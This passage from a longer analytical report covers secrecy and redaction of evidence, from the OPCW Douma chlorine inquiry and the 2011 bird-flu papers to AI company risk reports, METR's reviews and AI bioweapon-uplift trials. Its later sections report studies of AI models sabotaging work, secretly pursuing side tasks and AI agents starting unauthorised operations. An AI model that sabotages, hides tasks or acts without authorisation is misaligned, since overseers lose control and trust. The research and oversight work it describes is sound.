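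The Mission's interim report in July 2018 ruled out nerve agents but listed various chlorinated chemicals from both buildings, according to Al-Bab (2018), a website on Middle Eastern politics. The OPCW's final *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), published on 1 March, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. The chemical was "likely" chlorine gas, and it was "possible" that the two cylinders were its source.

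### The leaks and the two inspectors

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published OPCW inspector Ian Henderson's internal engineering assessment of the cylinders, dated two days before the final report. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft.

The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said the Mission had left the assessment out because it "pointed at possible attribution", according to SABC News. Evidence of that kind is hard to separate from the rest. The Mission had published three other experts' view that the damage fitted falling cylinders, which also pointed towards a culprit because the rebels had no aircraft.

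In November 2019 WikiLeaks published an email in which a member of the Mission's team accused the OPCW of altering the original findings to make the evidence seem more conclusive. More documents followed. In January 2020 Henderson told an informal meeting of UN Security Council members that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had occurred. The United Nations (2020) recorded that he also said he was not a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

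Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) describes how the Syrian government's defenders used the leaks to argue that the OPCW had manipulated its findings to justify the air strikes. But the online investigative group Bellingcat and other independent experts concluded that the documents did not undermine the final report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*.

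Arias had meanwhile ordered an inquiry into the leaks. His deputy, Melono, told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020) that she had led it with two outside investigators. They published their conclusions in February 2020 in the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls the two former officials Inspector A and Inspector B.

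Inspector A, who wrote the engineering assessment, had helped the Mission from its command post in Damascus and taken measurements at one site. After his team leader told him not to contact outsiders, he enlisted university professors and misled them into thinking that the OPCW had engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained some of the OPCW's most strictly protected files. Inspector B belonged to the Mission but never left the command post, because he had not completed the training for fieldwork. He raised concerns about a draft of the interim report, then agreed in writing to the published version. After leaving the OPCW in August 2018, he continued to discuss confidential material with its staff.

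The inquiry found that both men, who had refused to cooperate with it, had committed serious breaches of confidentiality, but it could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. That April, the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW sent a list of questions about the inquiry in its *Note Verbal* (2020).

The inquiry did not test whether Henderson's engineering was right. The OPCW pointed out that both men had missed the last seven months of the investigation, when the Mission did most of its analysis. Their absence is a good reason to give less weight to their view of the whole case, but a weaker reason to discount Henderson's calculation about a cylinder and a hole, because other engineers could check it regardless of what he had missed.

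### The cylinders

The Identification Team finally addressed the engineering in January 2023. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the cylinder on the apartment block had killed 43 people. The team had reviewed more than 19,000 files and 66 witness statements and consulted ten outside experts.

Henderson had modelled a drop of at least 500 metres on to the apartment block and calculated that the cylinder should have gone right through the terrace. Because it was found with its nose in the hole, he concluded that someone had probably put it into an existing crater. The team's experts replied that he had given no reason for choosing 500 metres. His results were evidence against a high drop but did not rule out a lower one.

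The experts matched the damage to an impact at about 55 metres per second, which would mean a drop of about 175 metres. As a rough check, an object falling 175 metres without air resistance lands at about 59 metres per second. If the cylinder hit the wall above the terrace first, it must have fallen from higher up, but the experts could not calculate how much higher.

Russia objected that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid gunfire. The team replied that the helicopters had flown after sunset, and that pilots and military analysts thought a height below 1,000 metres was consistent with the aircraft's specifications. This shows only that a low flight was possible. Flight records might have settled the point, but neither Syria nor Russia supplied any.

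Russia also thought a mortar or artillery shell had made the hole in the terrace. It cited fragment marks on the walls and similar holes in neighbouring roofs. The Mission had found none of the fragmentation it would expect from an explosion.

In the other building, Henderson could not understand how the cylinder had passed through the roof with its valve intact and then landed on the bed, which was not under the hole. The cylinder and its metal frame had measured about 167.5 centimetres, slightly longer than the 166-centimetre hole. The team's experts calculated that the impact had bent and torn the frame, shortening it to about 150 centimetres. They thought the cylinder could then have hit the floor, turned over and bounced on to the bed.

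The bounce is the least convincing part of the explanation, because the experts showed only that it could have happened. But staging the scene would have meant carrying nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs in two buildings, during heavy shelling, without anyone recording it. The team also tested whether someone could have staged the scene more simply, by dropping the cylinder from a neighbouring building. In trials it commissioned, a replica fell 16 metres, about the drop from the tallest neighbouring building to the roof above the bedroom, and did not break through a copy of that roof.

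Outside engineers can check much of this. The OPCW published the dimensions, estimated weights, impact speeds and many photographs, and Henderson's assessment is public because of the leak. But the three expert reports the Mission commissioned remain unpublished. The cylinders are also gone; Syria told the OPCW in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them a month earlier.

Open-source investigators had studied the cylinders without access to the confidential evidence. Bellingcat reported in *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) that it had examined public videos within days of the attack and counted at least 34 bodies in the apartment block. In June 2018 The New York Times and Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, built a digital model of the terrace from published footage. They matched a grid pattern on the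 cylinder to metal mesh lying near it and concluded that the cylinder had fallen from the air. The Identification Team's experts made the same match in 2023. Anyone can repeat the comparison with the published images, without having to trust the OPCW.

### The chlorine traces

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the laboratories looked for compounds it leaves in wood, concrete and fabric. In the email that WikiLeaks published, the writer complained that a draft report exaggerated these traces, most of which were only a few parts per billion, and thought that household bleach might explain them.

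Bellingcat (2020) posted two leaked drafts, one that based its conclusion on "the levels" of chlorinated compounds and another that relied on "the high levels". The final report of 2019 used "the levels", so the Mission did not keep the wording that the email criticised. The report still left open how much the small quantities could prove.

In 2023 the Identification Team based its argument on the type of compound found. Bleach can attach up to three chlorine atoms to phenols, which are chemicals present in many ordinary materials, but the team's chemist found no scientific report of bleach attaching a fourth. Adding the fourth requires chlorine gas at high concentration. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound in both buildings. Some pesticides also contain it, but always alongside a five-chlorine compound that was absent here.

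Pine and other conifer wood from both buildings contained a pair of compounds that no single chemical other than chlorine gas would produce. Scientists did not generally know about the pair in 2018, so a forger would have had little reason to fake it. At the apartment block, samples from near the cylinder contained more heavily chlorinated compounds than samples from the street. Someone staging the attack with bleach would have had to reproduce that pattern without knowing where the inspectors would take samples.

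This is a good answer to the complaint about tiny amounts, because a trace can be strong evidence if it has only one plausible source. Two weaknesses remain. First, the only sample from the apartment block that contained the four-chlorine compound came from a third party, who collected it the day after the attack, and the team had to reconstruct its chain of custody. The inspectors took the bedroom samples themselves, so those do not have this problem. Second, a laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine gas for comparison, but the OPCW describes no similar test with bleach.

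The 2023 report names the compounds without giving their concentrations, so outside chemists can assess the reasoning but not the quantities. In 2019, Russia said that the Mission's two laboratories had agreed on a chlorinated compound in only one of 33 environmental samples. The OPCW replied that it considered each laboratory's findings factual, but did not explain why they differed.

The two sides disagreed less about chlorine than about the cylinders. Russia told the OPCW that it did not challenge the possible presence of chlorine gas on the cylinders.

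### The toxicologists

In December 2019 WikiLeaks published the minutes of a June 2018 meeting at which Mission staff consulted toxicologists. According to the minutes, the toxicologists saw no correlation between the victims' symptoms and chlorine. Chlorine normally takes hours to fill the lungs with fluid, but the videos showed heavy foam at the mouths of people who seemed to have collapsed quickly. Chlorine also has a strong smell, so one would expect people to run away.

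The Identification Team gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who had not worked on the case. The toxicologist concluded that the accounts fitted a sudden release of chlorine at a high dose. The team estimated the concentration at 1,000 parts per million or more, and noted that concentrations above 400 can kill within minutes.

Two computer models of the gas suggested why people had not escaped. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it would have poured down the stairwell, the only way out of the flats, and reached deadly levels on the second floor within a minute. Residents had also learned to climb to higher floors in a chemical attack, which in this building took them towards the cylinder.

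The team acknowledged that chlorine is not the only possible cause of any of the symptoms, and that the symptoms are convincing only alongside the other evidence. Its report rebuts Henderson's assessment at length, but its chapter on symptoms does not mention the toxicologists consulted in 2018. A reader who knows about the leaked minutes therefore cannot tell whether those experts were wrong about chlorine or lacked the later information about the building.

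This is the hardest of the three disputes for outsiders to check. The toxicologist is anonymous, the witness accounts are secret and nobody examined the bodies after burial. The OPCW considered exhuming them in 2018, but Syria set conditions and the OPCW dropped the idea. Outside doctors can study the videos, but the two groups of experts seem to have disagreed about those same images.

### Naming the Syrian air force

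To identify who had dropped the cylinders, the team relied more heavily on sources it would not name. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight observations showed five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase that evening and five circling over Douma at matching times. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace. Both flew this type of helicopter, but the team had no conclusive information that anyone other than the Syrians had operated these.

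The team also explained which evidence it had left out. At least two sources said that officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine munitions that evening, but the team could not corroborate this well enough to rely on it. It left out a supposed transcript of a pilot's radio call because it could not connect it to the attack.

Syria learned the alleged time, airbase, aircraft and military unit. This was a usable gist by the standard of the European terrorism cases, because Syria could have answered with flight logs without knowing who had watched its helicopters. Like every member state, Syria also had access to a confidential annex containing the paragraphs the OPCW had redacted from the public report. Many of the visible redactions cover commanders' names, but the report redacts a general's name in one passage and then prints it two sentences later.

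Arias presented the findings to the Security Council, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. Western governments accepted them, but Russia and the Syrian government continued to deny that Syria had carried out a chemical attack.

### Testimony after the Syrian government fell

Soon after rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, two doctors and a nurse who had treated patients in Douma told Agence France-Presse that officials had coerced them into giving false testimony to international investigators. The Identification Team had reported in 2023 that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats.

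Their accounts weaken the evidence of the witnesses Russia presented in The Hague in April 2018 to deny the attack, but they do not show who dropped the cylinders. They also suggest that the OPCW had good reason to hide its witnesses' identities, though that reason may now be weaker. Some witnesses might now agree to let the OPCW publish their statements. Syria's new government has promised to cooperate with the OPCW, so investigators may also be able to look for the air force's flight records.

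### Secrecy and the treatment of dissent

Some of the distrust over Douma resulted from protecting witnesses. Readers could not compare individual statements or question the people who made them, and no change in management would have removed that problem. Other secrecy protected people less. The OPCW could probably have published the experts' cylinder reports without their names, and publishing the concentrations of chlorinated compounds would not have exposed a witness.

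The OPCW also damaged its credibility by how it handled disagreement. The public learned of Henderson's assessment from a leak, which made it look suppressed. Arias then responded mainly by criticising the two inspectors' conduct. In a news report archived by CIMPLE, he said that when their views "could not gain traction, they took matters into their own hands". The inquiry's account of the USB drive supports that criticism, but criticising their conduct did not address whether the cylinders had fallen from the air.

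A detailed public reply to the assessment came more than three and a half years after the leak. The reply's main points concerned an unexplained drop height and the size of a bent metal frame, and neither depended on a protected witness. The Mission could have published the disagreement and its answer with its final report in March 2019. Similarly, if one biologist reading State A's transcripts thought the instructions would fail, the panel could report that opinion and the others' reply without printing the instructions.

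## Publishing findings with the dangerous parts removed, from bird flu in 2011 to AI in 2026

In 2011 two teams of scientists made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu passes between people, so the experiments suggested that the virus could one day cause a human pandemic. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his team's to *Nature*. Both papers explained how the teams had made the virus spread this way.

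### The two bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts. On 20 December 2011 it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, its chair, Paul Keim, called the worst-case scenarios "just enormous". The NIH, the agency that had funded the research, said the board was worried about people who might wish to do harm (NIH, 2012).

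The board could only advise. Fouchier's team disagreed with the board but sent *Science* a revised manuscript, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, acknowledged the board's motives but thought public health depended on the full details of flu research.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised their papers, and the government asked the board to review them again. On 29 and 30 March the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had made some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

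Those 18 people had read the same manuscript but disagreed about what it would let someone do. Most thought Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The others thought the mutations did, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse the research.

The two groups also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to improve the monitoring of flu in animals and people. It also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and might cooperate less. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that existing monitoring could not spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

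Both groups agreed that the government needed a secure way to send sensitive findings to researchers and health officials who legitimately needed them. No such system existed, and the board noted that many of the obstacles to building one were legal. Without one, cutting the methods from the papers would also have withheld those methods from the people tracking the virus. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the US health secretary accepted the new recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

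The board published its vote and the minority's reasons, which is more than the OPCW did over the Douma cylinders. But it met in closed session, and its evidence included unpublished data on the virus and a classified security briefing. Outsiders could follow the argument but couldn't tell how much that evidence had changed members' minds.

### A custodian for the withheld data

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025), which came with the kind of system the board had wanted. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences that encode toxins or parts of dangerous pathogens. Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI design software could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening tools did not reliably detect. They worked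 with four DNA companies to test and improve the tools.

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team began the project in late 2023 and borrowed a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers keep a flaw secret until a fix is available. It worked in confidence with outside partners for ten months and published only after screening companies had widely adopted the improvements. It also consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint.

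The paper is public, but a nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to the sensitive data and code. It sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is, from low-risk summaries to the most critical software. Access works as follows:

- **Who may apply:** Researchers can apply by giving their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material.
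- **Who decides:** A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms.
- **Who pays:** Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the storage and the access programme permanently.

IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if it closed.

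A custodian that needed a new grant from Microsoft every year might hesitate to give access to Microsoft's critics. The endowment reduces that pressure, though Microsoft, whose work is open to checking, still chose the custodian. The non-disclosure terms could cause more trouble, because a scientist who found a serious error in the restricted data would need some way to describe it publicly. The agreement should settle in advance what a critic may publish.

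The bird flu board had a harder case because it was asking reluctant scientists to limit access, whereas Microsoft's team wanted to do so. DNA companies could also update their software before Microsoft's paper appeared, but nobody could protect the world's population against a new flu strain in ten months.

State A could leave its full transcripts with a body like IBBIS and publish a version without the laboratory steps. But a committee that admits only scientists doing relevant research might turn away the person State B most wanted to send, such as a government lawyer or an expert from its own weapons laboratory. The two states would have to agree on who qualifies before any accusation. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes similar tiers for the tools themselves, with tighter access to riskier ones.

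### What AI companies remove from their risk reports

AI companies redact their own safety reports, and for more reasons than keeping dangerous biology secret. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It may remove material to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and the policy allows for other reasons. Anthropic promises to mark each cut and to try to give a brief reason.

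The company also shares the full reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version was misleading. It must bring in an outside reviewer whenever two conditions both hold:

1. The report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research.
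2. The cuts remove so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* called the first condition a very high bar. On the second, Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body within the company's structure) decide whether the cuts go too far. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review when the two conditions do not hold, and to approve the reviewers. The company must carry out any review the trust requests, so the decision no longer rests only with the people who run the company.

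Anthropic had already tried outside review voluntarily in 2025, when it gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, both the full and redacted versions of a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the cuts by what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

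The cuts covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed, and the state of its internal research. METR found the cuts justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise one hidden part, the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, but kept the estimate itself secret. Readers could at least tell that evidence important to the conclusion existed and that METR had seen it.

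In a second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR said one of the four contained none, though it agreed the material was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. Someone who had read only the public version could not have identified these minor problems.

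Companies sometimes redact the reviewer's work too. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from its public report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

### California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety documents. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

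The law does not require an outsider to read the uncut version. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. A company that blacked out a failed test and claimed success would risk those penalties, but the state would first need a reason to investigate. Five years is also a short time to keep the evidence, given that the B-29 accident report reached the engineers' families about half a century after the crash.

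Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep a company's information confidential once they receive it. It protects trade secrets, source code, national security, and the integrity of inspections and legal proceedings. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need to assess a risk, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not entitle a company to withhold a document from the Commission because it is secret. This gives investigators a stronger position than a right to read redacted reports would, although deletion could prevent anyone from re-examining the evidence years later.

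Before the European Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose AI model, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people the right to see their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy. The AI Act leaves the detailed procedure to separate Commission rules.

If the evidence consisted of dangerous answers from the provider's own model, the Commission would have little reason to hide them from the provider. It could more easily justify withholding evidence if a competitor had run the tests with secret methods, or if an employee had leaked the results. The provider might then receive a version with those details removed. If it challenged the fine, the judges could ask for the full evidence, as they did in Kadi's case.

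### When redaction hides weak evidence

Readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides correct instructions or useless ones. If State A publishes a transcript with a gap marked "laboratory steps removed", most readers will assume that the steps would have worked, though the model may have made an error that would have ruined the experiment. State A might have removed the passage in good faith, since even flawed instructions can help an expert, but the cut would still make its case look stronger.

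METR's reviews of Anthropic provide some evidence on how often this happens, but they cover only one company, which volunteered. METR did not find that the marked redactions concealed a serious weakness. It found more problems with evidence that Anthropic had summarised or left out without marking it.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. The most important one asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would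 have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given a different answer. Before reporting the result, Anthropic contacted those five but did not similarly question the people whose answers implied less risk. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote an updated review on that assumption.

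The report had no marked redactions for METR to assess. Anthropic had not cut anything from a published text, so a rule requiring companies to label every cut would not have exposed the problem. METR found the problem by asking for the material behind a summary.

In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because the public had used the model for months without reports of it automating an important field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available for an unreleased model, and nobody would want to wait for it if the question was whether a model could help make a weapon.

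An unpublished flaw can make a company's model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments, on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks, had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this, and so less dangerous, than the published results suggested. METR still became slightly more doubtful about the company's other experiments, and public readers should have had the information to do the same.

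A reviewer can correct such errors only if it is free to report them. Under the agreement for the February report, Anthropic could veto METR's review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR was also free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared.

METR had more editorial independence in a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could withdraw without METR revealing it, and could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. METR noted a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that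 it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it needs good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider especially relevant.

METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but its position differs from that of the lawyers in the World Trade Organization's aircraft cases, who read the other side's unredacted figures and wanted to find mistakes. In a dispute between states, the accused, State B, could supply that motive by choosing one of the biologists who read State A's transcripts. That biologist could ask for every conversation State A's testers recorded, including those in which the model refused or gave wrong advice. Sealing the whole set cryptographically at the time of the tests would make it harder for State A to omit conversations that weaken its case later. The biologists could then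 publish how many conversations they had read, how many contained workable instructions, and whether any of the removed passages weakened State A's case.

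## Testing for weapons uplift with harmless tasks, 2023 to 2026

An evaluator can often avoid producing dangerous material that would need redacting by using a proxy task, a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. For example, a model that can work out why a harmless virus failed to grow could probably do the same for a dangerous one, and the evaluator can publish the result without revealing dangerous instructions.

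Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and most studies compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet. In its April 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could achieve with 2023 tools. States A and B would have to agree on a baseline in advance, because a new model might give large uplift over 2023 tools but almost none over models that anyone can already download.

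### Questions about the surrounding knowledge

The early tests were multiple-choice quizzes. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of 2024, had 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that came close to dangerous knowledge but left out the most sensitive parts. Anyone could download the questions, and they mostly tested recall, so a high score is now weak evidence of what a model could help somebody do.

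The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 covers practical problems instead, such as why an experiment went wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions require interpreting an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick all the true ones, so guessing rarely works. Virologists who could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues, scored about 22 percent. In the newest result, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's flagship model scored about 61 percent.

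Because the questions are not public, outsiders can see the scores but cannot judge whether the questions are good or the marking is right. The test also compares a model with an expert, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. A novice using the model might not know what to ask, or might not notice a wrong answer.

### People working with and without a model

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift on questions of this kind in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to one condition or the other.

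Novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four test sets that experts had also taken, novices using AI beat experts using only the internet, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that people more skilled at using the models would have gained more. The paper reports the scores, but some of the test sets are proprietary.

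Planning trials come closer to a weapons task. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

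The trial was one of several tests behind Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to need stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them. Results from groups that small depend a lot on chance, because one or two unusually able people can shift the average. The task was a proxy only in that nobody built anything. The plans themselves were dangerous, so the public could see the outcome but not the plans Deloitte had graded.

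Anthropic has since moved part of this work to harmless subjects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes expert teams working on a bacteriophage problem (bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria) and a rare-earth problem. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth problem thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

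People estimated those time savings by imagining how they would have managed without the model, which is weaker evidence than results from a control group. Mowshowitz also asked what score would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Without knowing that score, an outsider cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold.

A comparison with the previous model can mislead in a similar way. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, describes a trial in which participants wrote a laboratory protocol for a published virus. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. This shows that the newer model helped more, but not how much either model helped beyond what a search engine could provide.

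### The Active Site laboratory trial

Written tests cannot show whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

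*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

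The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI having no effect or even lowering the chance of success, but a fourfold improvement like the one in the written study looks unlikely.

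Because the virus was harmless, the paper could describe the tasks and the criteria for success in detail. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security still assessed the risks before authorising publication. Two of the study's funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board.

The trial's original paper counted 56 members of the AI group as requesting the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. Other researchers later examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so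 as many as 41 percent of those who got that far succeeded.

Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so other novices might have done worse even with the right materials. But the models' bad advice clearly explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. State B could cite the trial's main result to argue that AI gives novices little help, while State A could cite the reanalysis to argue that newer models would help more. A panel would need the underlying records, as well as the published percentages, to decide between these arguments.

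### Classified tests of nuclear knowledge

A private company cannot easily test a model on nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant information is classified. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would help people misuse nuclear technology. Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings.

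After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an automated filter that labels conversations. Anthropic then wrote artificial test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency checked the filter's labels. The filter caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

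Since 96.2 percent of the labels were right, nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations could make no mistakes on 80 prompts but would still wrongly flag many conversations in real traffic, where nuclear weapons queries are rare. In use, the filter flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, though a later review step correctly identified them as harmless.

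The NNSA knew what it had asked Claude and which answers worried it. It gave Anthropic a list of warning signs and checked the company's filter, and the public received the filter's error rates. No one can tell from the published figures whether Claude could have helped anyone build a nuclear weapon. If State A's nuclear agency based an accusation on such tests, the laboratory in State B might be unable to respond, because it would not know which of its model's answers counted as dangerous. But the NNSA's list suggests that an agency can describe a category of dangerous help without revealing the secret behind it, which is roughly what an adequate gist requires.

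OpenAI released even less about one test of GPT-6.2 Astra. In a secure environment, two experts in pandemic science tried to draw dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards. They shared no details outside the testing group. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the only published result, the experts' verdict that the model showed weakness at thinking up new biological threats. OpenAI still rated the model High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of dangerous ideas would be an information hazard. But OpenAI chose to publish a reassuring verdict, and readers would trust it more if the company had promised before the test to publish the verdict either way.

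### From a good score to a breach

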